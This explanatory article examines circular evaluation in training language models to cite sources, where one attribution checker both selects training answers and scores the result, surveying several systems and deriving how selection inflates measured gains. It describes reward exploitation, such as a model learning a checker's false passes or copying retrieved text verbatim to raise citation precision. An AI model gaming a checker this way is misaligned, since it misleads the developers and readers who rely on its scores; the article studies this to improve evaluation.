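# Circular evaluation of citation training: when one checker both trains and scores a model

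## How citation quality is scored and how a checker enters training

Long-form question answering is the task of answering questions that need several sentences rather than a single name or date. A language model (a program that generates text by predicting what comes next) can do this from its training alone, but its answers often contain claims that are false or can't be traced to a source. Many systems therefore search a collection of documents first, give the model the best-matching passages along with the question, and instruct it to cite passages after each sentence. Readers can then check whether a cited passage supports the sentence.

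A citation helps only if the cited text supports the statement, and checking this by hand is slow. Researchers therefore use an attribution checker, a model that makes this judgment automatically. A developer can also sample many answers, use a checker to select the ones that cite well, and train the model on those. Often the developer then scores the trained model with the same checker, a practice called circular evaluation. The model may have learned to cite better, to produce citations that this particular checker accepts, or some of both. Having people, or a checker that wasn't used in training, judge the answers tests how much of the reported improvement remains.

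### The human standard

Automatic scores substitute for a human judgment that *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) calls "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A sentence *s* is attributable to a set of source passages *P* if a generic hearer would agree with the statement "According to *P*, *s*". The generic hearer is an idealization, and in practice the judgment comes from a pool of raters who differ in what they already know and in how strictly they apply the test.

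The test lets raters do some reasoning from the source. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes, even though the reader has to work out his age from the two dates. "He was 25 years old" is harder to judge, because a rater must first work out from the conversation who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to. Raters therefore judge whether a sentence is interpretable before they judge whether the source supports it.

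A sentence that faithfully repeats a mistaken source is fully attributable under AIS, which does not test whether the sentence is true. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

### ALCE and its entailment model

The benchmark behind much of the work on citation training is ALCE, which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It takes 1,000 questions from each of three datasets:

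- ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, where a good answer covers several readings of the question.
- QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list, such as the films in which a given actor appeared.
- ELI5 has how, why and what questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

Systems retrieve 100-word passages from Wikipedia for ASQA and QAMPARI, and from a large filtered web crawl for ELI5. Each sentence of an answer, or each list item in QAMPARI, counts as one statement and may cite up to three passages.

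ALCE's checker, TRUE, is an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. It is a version of T5-11B, a text model with 11 billion parameters. It takes a premise (the cited passages) and a hypothesis (the statement), and outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis. The name comes from *TRUE*, in which Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) compared methods for detecting text that its source does not support. Their entailment model was trained on a single dataset. The version in ALCE was trained on six, which contain sentence pairs, paraphrases and short claims with evidence. None of the six consists of long answers with citations to retrieved passages, so TRUE's task in ALCE is somewhat different from the one it was trained for.

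Write $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$ for the checker's output, 1 or 0. Let an answer have $n$ statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and let $C_i$ be the set of passages that $s_i$ cites. A statement has a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and the cited passages, joined together, entail it:

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = 1 \iff C_i \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1.$$

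Citation recall is the average of this over all statements in the answer. Citation precision looks at each citation separately and penalizes padding. A citation $c$ in $C_i$ is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

$$\text{(a)}\ \ \phi(c, s_i) = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{(b)}\ \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}), s_i) = 1.$$

A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the statement on its own and the other citations support the statement without it. A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Citation precision is the average of these values over all citations. Many papers also report citation F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

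An invented example shows how the rules work. Someone asks when the Carrow Point lighthouse was built and why it closed, and the search returns four passages:

- A: "Builders finished the Carrow Point lighthouse in 1871."
- B: "The keepers at Carrow Point kept goats."
- C: "The Carrow Point lighthouse closed in 1968. Visitors have climbed the tower since 1985."
- D: "Silt blocked the harbour at Carrow Point, and the lighthouse closed as a result."

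The model answers in three sentences:

1. The Carrow Point lighthouse dates from 1871 (citing A and B).
2. It closed in 1968 because silt had blocked the harbour (citing C and D).
3. The tower is now a museum (citing C).

| Statement | Recall | Citation | Supports it alone? | Do the others suffice? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | yes | no | 1 |
| 1 | | B | no | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | C | no | no | 1 |
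| 2 | | D | no | no | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | C | no | no others | 0 |

Citation recall is 2/3 (67%), citation precision is 3/5 (60%), and F1 is 63%. The citation to the passage about goats earns no point for precision. The citations to passages C and D each earn one, because one passage has the date, the other has the reason, and the statement needs both.

Now suppose the checker wrongly accepts the third sentence because it treats a tower that is open to visitors as a museum. This is a false pass, meaning that the checker counts a statement as supported when a careful human reader would not. Recall rises to 100%, precision to 80% and F1 to 89%, although the answer is the same. In a single answer this error is noise, but if training makes a model produce more sentences of this kind, its score rises without any improvement in its citations.

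A system can also easily get good citation scores with unhelpful answers. Gao and colleagues tried returning the first two sentences of the top retrieved passage as the whole answer, with a citation to that passage. On ASQA, this scored 98.7% on both citation measures but recovered only 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT with ordinary prompting. ALCE therefore reports correctness and fluency alongside citation quality.

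### Scoring with a language model instead

In LongBench-Cite, a newer benchmark, the model receives a long document or set of documents and cites individual sentences from it. The scoring checker, which produces the reported benchmark score, is GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI prompted to grade each statement and each citation. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. According to *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the benchmark, GPT-4o grades whether the cited text supports a statement fully or only partially, and whether each citation is relevant. The benchmark also tracks the length of citations, because support would be easy to find if a model cited half the document.

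The two methods treat partial support differently. ALCE counts a passage that supports half of a statement as irrelevant whenever the other citations support the whole statement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this penalizes some citations unfairly. A prompted judge can give partial credit, but its verdicts then depend on the wording of the prompt and the underlying model.

### Four places where a checker can enter

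A checker becomes a training checker when its verdicts are used to filter, rank or reward the answers a model learns from. This can happen in three ways, and a fourth route involves no training.

**Reranking at answer time** means sampling several answers to a question and keeping the one the checker scores highest. In the paper that introduced ALCE, Gao and colleagues sampled four answers and kept the one with the best citation recall according to TRUE. They warned that the automatic scores might be biased in this setting, and had people check the result. Reranking is the simplest case to study because it only selects among answers and doesn't change the model.

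**Filtering data for fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In Ye, Sun and colleagues' *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (2023), a base model writes several answers to each question. TRUE then links each sentence to the passage that supports it best, provided the support clears a threshold. Sentences without such a passage go on a list of unsupported statements. The answer with the highest average support, as scored by TRUE, becomes the training example, along with the citations TRUE added. This average is very nearly the same measure as citation recall.

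A filter can also be trained on human judgments of citations. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) describes one that left nearly 8,000 examples for training.

**Ranking preference pairs.** A preference pair consists of two answers to the same question, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains a model to make the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable, relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. It changes the model most on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO needs no separate reward model, but someone or something must still mark the better answer.

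*Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses TRUE to help select training examples. Its method, START, samples several answers per question and gives a reward of zero to any answer with a statement that fails TRUE's check. Among the rest, it favours answers that cover more of the expected content and are not swayed by irrelevant documents. The highest-scoring answer becomes a fine-tuning example. START then pairs it with answers that cite well but cover little, and with answers that cover a lot but cite badly, and trains on the pairs with DPO. The whole cycle runs three times, so TRUE's verdicts influence the model in every round.

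In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored higher. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turned ALCE's measures into rewards. Each sentence receives +0.2 if the checker finds that its citations support it and −0.2 if not, and each citation receives +0.2 or −0.2 depending on whether the checker finds it relevant. The model also receives a reward for correct content and a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Each reward is applied at the end of the sentence or citation it concerns, so the feedback is tied to the specific text that passed or failed the check.

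Rewards of this kind are still in use, now mostly with LLM judges. *DR Tulu* (2025) and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) both describe agents that search for sources and write long answers, and include a citation reward from a judge. In *DR Tulu*, the judge gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Under the *DEEPRUBRIC* prompt, a statement counts as fully supported when "most information" in it comes from the cited text. This is looser than AIS, which requires the source to support the whole statement.

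### How close the two checkers are

Whether this makes a benchmark score misleading depends on how closely the training signal resembles the scoring checker. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem, in which one language model writes training data and a related model judges the student trained on it. They distinguished cases where the two were the same model, where one was derived from the other, and where both belonged to the same family. The more closely the two were related, the more the judge favoured the student. Citation checkers mostly select answers rather than write them, but a similar scale of closeness is useful here.

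START is the clearest case of one model both training and scoring another. A single released version of TRUE selects the fine-tuning examples, helps build the preference pairs and produces the reported citation scores. Any kind of sentence that TRUE wrongly accepts can therefore pass through every stage undetected.

In the intermediate case, the training and scoring checkers are different models that share a family or training data. Huang, Hu and colleagues, for example, used TRUE to select answers for fine-tuning, but found it too slow for reinforcement learning and replaced it at that stage with a smaller classifier, also built on T5. They then scored the result with TRUE-based measures. Two such models will disagree on some sentences, but they may well make many of the same mistakes, and their different names give little indication of how many.

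At the other end, the training signal has no evident connection to the scoring checker. The reward in Chuang and colleagues' *SelfCite* does not come from a checker's verdict at all. It comes from the probabilities that the answering model itself assigns to a statement $r$. If $E$ is the cited text and $D$ the full set of documents, the reward for the citation is

$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid D \setminus E).$$

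The reward is high when the statement stays probable given only the cited text and becomes improbable once that text is removed. GPT-4o then does the scoring on LongBench-Cite. It is a held-out judge, a checker that scores answers but took no part in selecting, ranking or rewarding the training answers.

Two signals with separate origins can still share a weakness. Chuang and colleagues noticed that their selected citations tended to be slightly longer, and that a model could learn simply to cite more text. They padded the shorter citations in the rejected answers to remove that cue. A judge that grades support could plausibly reward longer citations too.

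Circular evaluation still has value. Honovich and colleagues cite both better evaluation and the filtering of training data as reasons for wanting good automatic checks, and a checker that always agreed with careful readers could do both jobs without harm. Real checkers don't always agree with them, so the size of the problem has to be measured. The measured gain is the rise in the scoring checker's score from the baseline to the improved system. The confirmed share is the gain that human annotators find on the same answers, divided by the measured gain. If the checker's score rises by 20 points and annotators find a gain of 15, the confirmed share is 75%.

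## Published citation gains and the checkers behind them

Calculating a confirmed share takes two numbers, but most papers on citation training emphasize only the measured gain. Six systems published since 2024 show how large these gains are and which checkers produced them. Most build on models now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but developers still train on checkers' verdicts in much the same ways.

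Huang and colleagues trained a model with rewards taken from ALCE's measures. *PA-RAG* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used TRUE to repair the citations in its training data. *Think&Cite* (Li and Ng, 2024) left the model unchanged and used TRUE to guide a search for the best answer. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduced Trust-Align, which also teaches models to decline questions that the retrieved passages can't answer. The other two systems are FRONT, from *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, and the research agent *DR Tulu*.

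| System | Checker that selects or rewards answers | Checker that scores | Baseline | Change from baseline to full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | TRUE, then a smaller classifier | TRUE | LLaMA-2-7B trained on ChatGPT's answers | ASQA: recall 74.80 → 77.83, precision 67.99 → 76.33. ELI5: recall 49.69 → 60.86, precision 45.71 → 60.23 |
| PA-RAG, Wu and colleagues | TRUE | TRUE | LLaMA-2-7B-chat, prompted | ASQA: recall 20.51 → 77.66, precision 34.51 → 76.82 |
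| Think&Cite, Li and Ng | TRUE | TRUE | GPT-4o, prompted | ASQA: recall 68.5 → 89.5, precision 75.6 → 87.1. ELI5: recall 53.1 → 85.6, precision 55.2 → 80.2 |
| Trust-Align, Song and colleagues | An entailment model | The same entailment model | FRONT on LLaMA-3.2-3B | ASQA: citation F1 57.46 → 84.21. ELI5: citation F1 41.97 → 55.87 |
| FRONT | A classifier trained on human labels | TRUE | LLaMA-2-7B with plain fine-tuning on the same data | ASQA: recall 67.67 → 77.70, precision 63.67 → 69.89. ELI5: recall 42.30 → 58.60, precision 40.06 → 55.33 |
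| *DR Tulu* | GPT-4.1-mini | Each benchmark's official protocol | The same model before reinforcement learning | Overall score on the benchmark SQAv2: 72.3 → 88.3 |

In the first four rows, the model that selects or rewards answers also scores the result. All four papers give enough detail for a reader to notice this, but only PA-RAG and the Trust-Align paper discuss the choice, and both defend it. Huang and colleagues warn that their correctness reward on ELI5 may not reflect true correctness, because the reference facts can be incomplete. They express no similar doubt about the citation rewards. The limitations Li and Ng list concern the amount of computation required and the range of datasets and search methods.

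START and AGREE, the method of Ye and colleagues, also select training answers with TRUE, as the previous section described.

### Huang and colleagues: from distillation to reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues started with LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta. With two examples in its prompt, the model cited so rarely that its citation recall was about 14% on both ASQA and ELI5. They therefore fine-tuned it on answers with citations that ChatGPT had written for questions from the three ALCE datasets. This distillation brought the model roughly level with ChatGPT. They added the rewards only after this step, so the distilled model is a useful baseline.

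As described earlier, the recall and precision rewards add or subtract 0.2 for each sentence and each citation. The third reward, for correctness, uses a list of facts that a good answer should contain. It adds 0.2 for each listed fact in the answer and subtracts 0.2 for each missing one, except that QAMPARI answers with at least five of the facts lose nothing for the rest.

The link between the recall reward and the benchmark score is easy to write down. If an answer has $n$ sentences, then $n \cdot \text{recall}$ of them earn +0.2 and the rest earn −0.2, so the total is

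$$0.2\,n\,(2 \cdot \text{recall} - 1).$$

Huang and colleagues define their reported scores through the rewards, so a sentence counts towards citation recall if it earned the positive reward. Among answers of equal length, the one with the highest recall reward therefore also has the highest citation recall. The same holds for precision among answers with equal numbers of citations.

Under this scheme, one false pass can add as much reward as two additional correct facts. In the lighthouse answer from the previous section, two of the three sentences and three of the five citations pass, which gives a citation reward of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the checker wrongly accepts the sentence about the museum, the citation reward rises by 0.8, to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Adding a missing fact to an answer raises the correctness reward by 0.4.

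The first training stage that uses these rewards is rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the developer fine-tunes it on the best one. Huang and colleagues applied the selection sentence by sentence:

1. The procedure keeps eight partial answers to a question.
2. The model writes two possible next sentences for each, making 16 candidates.
3. The three rewards, added together, rank the candidates, and the best eight go on to the next step.
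4. This continues until the answers are complete or reach a limit, which is five sentences for ASQA and ELI5.
5. The highest-ranked answer becomes a training example.

TRUE supplies the citation rewards throughout, so it affects each answer several times before the answer is finished. Huang and colleagues also sampled 16 complete answers and selected the one with the highest total reward, calculated the same way. On ELI5, citation recall was 54.10% when they selected whole answers and 58.75% when they selected sentence by sentence. TRUE also determines citation recall, so using the checker more often gave a higher score from the same checker. The model may have learned more from the detailed feedback, or it may have picked up more of TRUE's errors.

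The second stage is reinforcement learning, for which the smaller classifier replaced TRUE. The scores rose at each stage:

| Stage | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 74.80 | 67.99 | 49.69 | 45.71 |
| After rejection sampling | 76.71 | 74.35 | 58.75 | 55.03 |
| After reinforcement learning | 77.83 | 76.33 | 60.86 | 60.23 |

Rejection sampling, the stage that used TRUE to choose the answers, accounts for about 9 of the 11 points gained in ELI5 recall. On QAMPARI the full method gained only about one point on each citation measure. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on all three datasets together favoured ordinary prose over lists.

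One result suggests that training with a reward from TRUE doesn't automatically raise a score from TRUE. On ELI5, TRUE also checks whether an answer contains the expected facts, and the correctness reward was based on those checks. The share of expected facts in the answers still fell slightly, from 12.03% to 11.54%. There was little room to improve because the retrieved passages contained only 9.13% of these facts.

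#### Removing the citation rewards

To find out what each reward contributed, Huang and colleagues trained separate models for each dataset, using rejection sampling alone. Without the two citation rewards, citation recall dropped from 77.65% to 49.51% on ASQA and from 61.27% to 41.06% on ELI5. On ASQA, recall was also lower than that of the distilled model they started from (69.30%), so rewarding correctness alone made the citations worse. The answers became longer and contained more of the expected facts.

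With only the citation rewards, citation recall rose a little further, to 79.42% on ASQA and 62.92% on ELI5, while the answers covered slightly fewer facts.

These results show that the citation rewards cause the higher citation scores. They can't show how much of the difference a reader would notice, because TRUE scored both versions. Huang and colleagues also observed that the trained models' answers were more extractive, meaning closer to the wording of the passages. Entailment models readily classify close paraphrases as supported, usually correctly, so the closer wording could raise both the score and the actual level of support.

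They also report that their model beats ChatGPT, with an ELI5 citation recall of 60.86% against 50.94%. If TRUE makes errors that a model can learn to exploit, this comparison favours their model, because only their model was trained on TRUE's verdicts.

#### New questions from experts

Huang and colleagues tested the same models on ExpertQA, a set of 2,169 questions that require specialist knowledge, none of which had appeared in training. The main citation measure there is AutoAIS, the share of sentences that an entailment model finds supported by their citations. It rose from 51.33% for the distilled model to 66.12% for the full method.

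The improvement therefore carries over to unfamiliar subjects. It is unclear whether it also carries over to an unfamiliar checker, because Huang and colleagues don't name the entailment model behind AutoAIS. The size of the gain depends on the automatic measure even when the questions are the same. On ExpertQA, citation recall rose by about 10 points under ALCE's measures, from 49.03% to 58.94%, compared with 15 points on AutoAIS.

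FActScore, which measures the share of an answer's claims that are factual, rose only slightly, from 83.46% to 83.78%. It was not used in the rewards. A model can learn to cite better without making its claims more accurate, so this result is consistent with the citation gain. The model trained with the full method also wrote 6,256 sentences, compared with 7,293 for the distilled model, which may have left it fewer difficult statements to support.

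### PA-RAG: repairing citations until the checker accepts them

Wu and colleagues used TRUE to rewrite citations as well as to judge them. They first had ChatGPT write answers from up to five passages that together contained all the expected short answers. ChatGPT's citations were often poor, so Wu and colleagues put each one through a repair procedure:

1. TRUE checks whether the cited passages support the statement.
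2. If they don't, the procedure goes through the possible combinations of passages to find one that TRUE accepts.
3. The procedure then removes citations that TRUE finds irrelevant.

Five passages can form 31 combinations, so a statement that none of the passages supports may get up to 31 chances to pass wrongly. These chances aren't independent, because the combinations overlap, but there are more of them than with a single check.

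Wu and colleagues kept only answers that contained every expected short answer and whose citations all passed. They trained the model on nearly 59,000 of these, then ran three rounds of DPO. The first round trained the model to use all the helpful passages, the second to ignore irrelevant ones, and the third to cite correctly. In the third round, the two texts in each preference pair are identical up to a faulty citation. The preferred text continues with the repaired citation, and the other with the citation that TRUE rejected. In this round, the model therefore learns little besides which citations TRUE accepts.

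The preferred answers score 100% on citation recall and precision because every citation in them had already passed TRUE's check. The trained models don't reach that level on new questions, but their gains are the largest in the table. Citation recall rose by an average of 49.77 points and precision by an average of 39.58 across three models and four datasets.

Most of the gain comes from the first stage, fine-tuning. For LLaMA-2-7B on ASQA, fine-tuning alone raised citation recall from 20.51% to 75.69%, and the three DPO rounds then raised it to 77.66%. The round devoted to citations added 2.4 points of recall and 5.2 points of precision. For LLaMA-3-8B on the Natural Questions dataset, that round lowered recall by 1.7 points and raised precision by 3.7.

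A gain of two to five points is much easier to doubt than the 57-point rise in recall, because a small increase in false passes would be enough to produce the smaller gain. For the whole 57-point rise to be false, TRUE would have to be wrong about more than half of the trained model's statements, which is hard to believe. Much of that rise probably reflects a model that cited badly learning to cite in the expected way.

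The trained models also improved on TriviaQA, which supplied no training questions. For LLaMA-2-7B, citation recall rose from 22.81% to 70.86%, and the share of expected short answers found in its responses rose from 67.69% to 72.52%. The answer measure uses exact string matching and doesn't involve TRUE, so it gives some independent evidence that the training helped, though not that it improved citations.

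Wu and colleagues defend using TRUE both to train and to score their models by citing ALCE's human evaluation, which found that TRUE's verdicts correlate with human judgment. Because that evaluation predates their models, it supports TRUE as a judge of ordinary answers but can't establish that its verdicts agree equally well with human judgment on answers from a model trained on those verdicts.

### Think&Cite: using the metric to guide a search

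Li and Ng's system needs no fine-tuning. It writes an answer one sentence at a time and uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which partial answers to continue. Each node holds a search query, the passages it returned, a new sentence and its citations, so the path from the top of the tree to a node is a partial answer.

The search repeats four steps, up to 30 times. It selects a promising node, writes possible next sentences, gives the new partial answers a reward, and passes that reward back to the earlier nodes on the path. To select a node $s$ with parent $p$, the system looks for the highest value of

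$$V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}},$$

where $V(s)$ is the average reward found through that node, $N$ counts visits and $w$ is set to 0.2. The first term favours nodes that have led to high rewards, and the second favours nodes that the search has rarely tried. Before writing a sentence, the language model also reviews its search query and can rewrite it if the passages look unhelpful.

The reward has two parts. One estimates text quality from another language model's probabilities. The other is citation F1 for the answer so far, which TRUE calculates from citation recall and precision.

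The precision rule in this reward differs slightly from ALCE's. Suppose a sentence gives the year builders finished the lighthouse and cites two passages that each state the year. ALCE counts both citations as relevant because each supports the sentence by itself. Li and Ng's rule scores both as zero because the sentence would still have support if either one were removed. Any citation that satisfies their stricter rule also satisfies ALCE's, so a search that does well on this reward is certain to do well on the benchmark's precision measure too.

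Think&Cite is more directly circular than training on TRUE's outputs. It uses TRUE to evaluate candidate answers to the test questions, and the benchmark then scores the chosen answer with TRUE as well. A trained model learns from TRUE's outputs on training questions but answers new questions without using TRUE.

With GPT-4o on ASQA, the full system reached a citation recall of 89.5%, 21 points above ordinary prompting. When Li and Ng removed the citation reward, so that TRUE had no influence on the answers, recall was still 81.3%. Nearly 13 of the 21 points therefore come from other parts of the system, such as planning, better search queries and the reward for text quality, and can't come from selecting on TRUE's errors. Precision rose by 11.5 points in the full system and by 4.8 without the citation reward, so a larger share of the precision gain than of the recall gain depends on TRUE.

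The points that depend on TRUE may still be real. Removing the citation reward also reduced the share of expected short answers, from 50.1% to 46.7%. ASQA checks for these by matching strings, so the citation reward seems to have steered the search towards answers that were better in a way TRUE doesn't measure.

### Trust-Align: an argument for using one checker

Trust-Align addresses a case that ALCE's citation measures leave out, in which the retrieved passages don't contain an answer and a model should say so rather than answer from memory. Song and colleagues built about 70,000 combinations of questions and passages, some of them unanswerable, and had a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B respond to each. About 41,000 responses contained errors. The researchers ranked these by severity, kept the worst half of the answerable and unanswerable cases, and obtained 19,000 preference pairs for DPO.

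The citation measures help decide which responses count as the worst. The severity of unsupported statements is 1 minus citation recall, and the severity of excessive citation is 1 minus citation precision. GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses to answerable questions from known correct facts and the passages that contain them, while the preferred response to an unanswerable question is a refusal.

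Song and colleagues say they use the same entailment model to build the training data and to evaluate responses, and they argue that this is the right choice. Entailment models differ in what they accept as support. For example, if a passage gives a formula and the question gives the values, one checker might accept the calculated result as supported while another rejects it. A model trained under one standard and scored under the other would lose points for doing what it had learned.

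This is a good reason to use the same definition of support in training and evaluation. The model may still learn the checker's mistakes, since these stay the same too. A developer could keep the original score for consistency and add a second score from a held-out judge.

The size of a reported gain also depends on the baseline. Song and colleagues report a 31.33-point rise in citation F1 on ELI5, but they compare their LLaMA-3.2-3B model with Self-RAG, an earlier system built on LLaMA-2-13B. Compared with FRONT, when both use LLaMA-3.2-3B, the rise is 13.9 points.

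Refusals also complicate the comparison. On ELI5, the FRONT model answered 86.9% of the questions and the Trust-Align model 17.5%. Song and colleagues classify only 207 of the 1,000 questions as answerable, so refusing most of them is reasonable. But citing well is easier when a model attempts only the questions with good passages. In an extreme case, LLaMA-3-8B with ordinary prompting answered 1.48% of the ASQA questions and had a citation F1 of 86.50%. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from choosing which questions to answer, which is useful but different from citing better on the same questions.

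### FRONT: human labels in the filter

FRONT trained its checker, a LLaMA-2-7B classifier, on 8,834 pairs of statements and cited documents from an earlier study of commercial search engines. People in that study had labelled each pair as full, partial or no support, and the classifier learned to predict these labels. FRONT then used it to check ChatGPT's answers, giving 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and discarded any answer with an average below 0.8.

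In the first stage of training, the model learns to copy out supporting quotations before it writes an answer. In the second, DPO teaches it to prefer the filtered ChatGPT answers to answers that a smaller model wrote from the same quotations. No checker compares the two sets of answers directly, because the stronger model's answers are assumed to be better.

FRONT uses TRUE only in the final scoring, yet its gains are similar to those of Huang and colleagues. Both groups trained LLaMA-2-7B and used a version fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers as a baseline. On ELI5, FRONT raised citation recall by 16 points and Huang and colleagues raised it by 11. The final recall scores on ASQA are almost identical, at 77.70% and 77.83%. A model can evidently reach this level of recall without training on TRUE's outputs.

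On precision, however, Huang and colleagues' model leads by about 6 points on ASQA and 5 on ELI5. This could reflect something it learned that is specific to TRUE. A simpler explanation is that they rewarded their model for leaving out unnecessary citations, whereas FRONT's filter checks only for support. The two projects also used different training questions, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

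### DR Tulu: citation rewards in a research agent

*DR Tulu* uses the more recent approach, in which a prompted language model judges long reports. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 16,000 examples of GPT-5 doing research with search tools. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. Most of the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini judged how well a report met each criterion.

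The rubrics change during training. At each step, GPT-4.1 compares several of the agent's reports and writes new criteria, including negative ones that penalize bad habits. The developers give the example of copying retrieved text word for word to maximize citation precision. New criteria can directly address this kind of reward exploitation when it starts, provided that GPT-4.1 detects it.

Reinforcement learning raised the score on SQAv2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, from 72.3 to 88.3. This score combines citation quality with other criteria such as relevance, so it isn't directly comparable with the ALCE results. The separate citation reward seems to have contributed little. When the developers continued one training run with and without it, the two versions performed about equally well.

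They also replaced both GPT models, the judge and the rubric writer, with Qwen3-8B, the model the agent started from. After 1,000 training steps, the agent scored 85.3 on SQAv2, compared with 85.8 when trained with the GPT models. Both agents were scored the same way, so if the agent had mainly learned the peculiarities of one judge, switching to such a different one should have made more difference. However, the developers also found that a higher reward during training did not always lead to a higher benchmark score.

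## Why selecting answers with an imperfect checker can inflate its score

If an imperfect checker has the same error rates on the old and new answers, it measures a smaller improvement than the real one. It can exaggerate the improvement only if its error rates differ between the two sets, and selecting answers by its verdicts makes them differ.

### Three parts of a measured gain

Take a large set of statements with citations. Let $p$ be the share that the cited text supports in the judgment of careful readers. Let $a$ be the chance that the checker passes a supported statement, and $b$ its false-pass rate, the chance that it passes an unsupported one. The checker's score is then

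$$m = ap + b(1-p).$$

Mark the baseline with 0 and the improved system with 1, and write $\Delta$ for the change between them. Substituting $a_1 = a_0 + \Delta a$ and $b_1 = b_0 + \Delta b$ into $m_1 - m_0$ and collecting terms gives

$$\Delta m = (a_0 - b_0)\,\Delta p + p_1\,\Delta a + (1-p_1)\,\Delta b.$$

The $\Delta p$ term is the real improvement, shrunk by the checker's errors. The other two terms come from changes that don't help readers. The $\Delta a$ term appears when the checker passes a larger share of the supported statements, and the $\Delta b$ term appears when it passes a larger share of the unsupported ones.

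If $a$ and $b$ stay fixed, only the first term remains, and $\Delta m = (a-b)\,\Delta p$. For any imperfect checker, $a-b$ is below 1, so the measured gain understates the true gain. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, a real improvement of 20 points would appear as 14, a confirmed share of 143%. This supports developers who score a model with the checker that trained it, because frequent checker errors are a reason to discount their gains only if the error rates are different on the new answers.

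### Choosing the best of four

Suppose a model answers each question with a single statement, and the cited text supports 70% of these statements. The checker has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, so the score is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. Now the model writes four candidates per question, and the system keeps one that passes, or any of them if none does. Assume for the moment that the candidates are independent.

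All four fail with probability $0.31^4$, or about 0.009, so the score rises to 0.991. The cited text supports 91.3% of the statements that pass (0.63/0.69) and 22.6% of those that fail (0.07/0.31). True support among the kept statements is therefore 0.991 × 0.913 + 0.009 × 0.226 = 0.907.

| | One candidate | Best of four | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True support, $p$ | 70.0% | 90.7% | +20.7 |
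| Supported statements that pass, $a$ | 90.0% | 99.8% | +9.8 |
| Unsupported statements that pass, $b$ | 20.0% | 92.3% | +72.3 |
| Score from the selecting checker | 69.0% | 99.1% | +30.1 |
| Score from an independent held-out judge | 69.0% | 83.5% | +14.5 |

The confirmed share is 20.7/30.1, or about 69%. Of the 30.1 points, 14.5 come from the real improvement, 8.9 from the rise in $a$ and 6.7 from the rise in $b$.

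The checker does not change, but its false-pass rate rises sharply because selection discards nearly everything it rejects, so most of the unsupported statements that remain are ones it wrongly passed. Readers are still much better off, because the share of unsupported statements falls from 30% to 9%.

Sampling more candidates doesn't change the confirmed share. Each time selection replaces a failing statement with a passing one, the score gains a full statement, while true support gains on average 0.913 − 0.226 = 0.687 of one. In general the confirmed share is

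$$P(\text{supported} \mid \text{pass}) - P(\text{supported} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{(a-b)\,p(1-p)}{m(1-m)},$$

which is below 1 for any imperfect checker. It also holds when each answer has several statements and the system keeps the answer with the most passes. With five independent statements per answer, choosing the best of four answers raises the score by 19.7 points and true support by 13.5, again 69%.

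The confirmed share depends on the baseline. If the cited text already supports 95% of statements, most statements that fail the check are good ones the checker has wrongly rejected, and the confirmed share drops to 28%. The last few points of a high citation score are therefore less trustworthy than the first twenty.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for this kind of selection that also covers candidates from several models. With a single model, true support can't rise above $ap/m$, the share of passing statements that are really supported. Here that ceiling is 91.3%, while the checker's score keeps rising towards 100%.

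### The bracket, and how shared errors break it

Suppose a held-out judge scores the same kept statements. It is as accurate as the selecting checker but makes its errors independently, so it still accepts 90% of the supported statements and 20% of the unsupported ones. It therefore measures a gain of (0.9 − 0.2) × 20.7 = 14.5 points, where 20.7 is the true gain. The selecting checker measures 30.1 points. In this model, the true gain always lies between the two measurements.

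When a held-out judge finds a smaller gain than the training checker did, the smaller figure can also be wrong. In the example it is off by 6 points, so the difference between the two gains does not equal the training checker's inflation.

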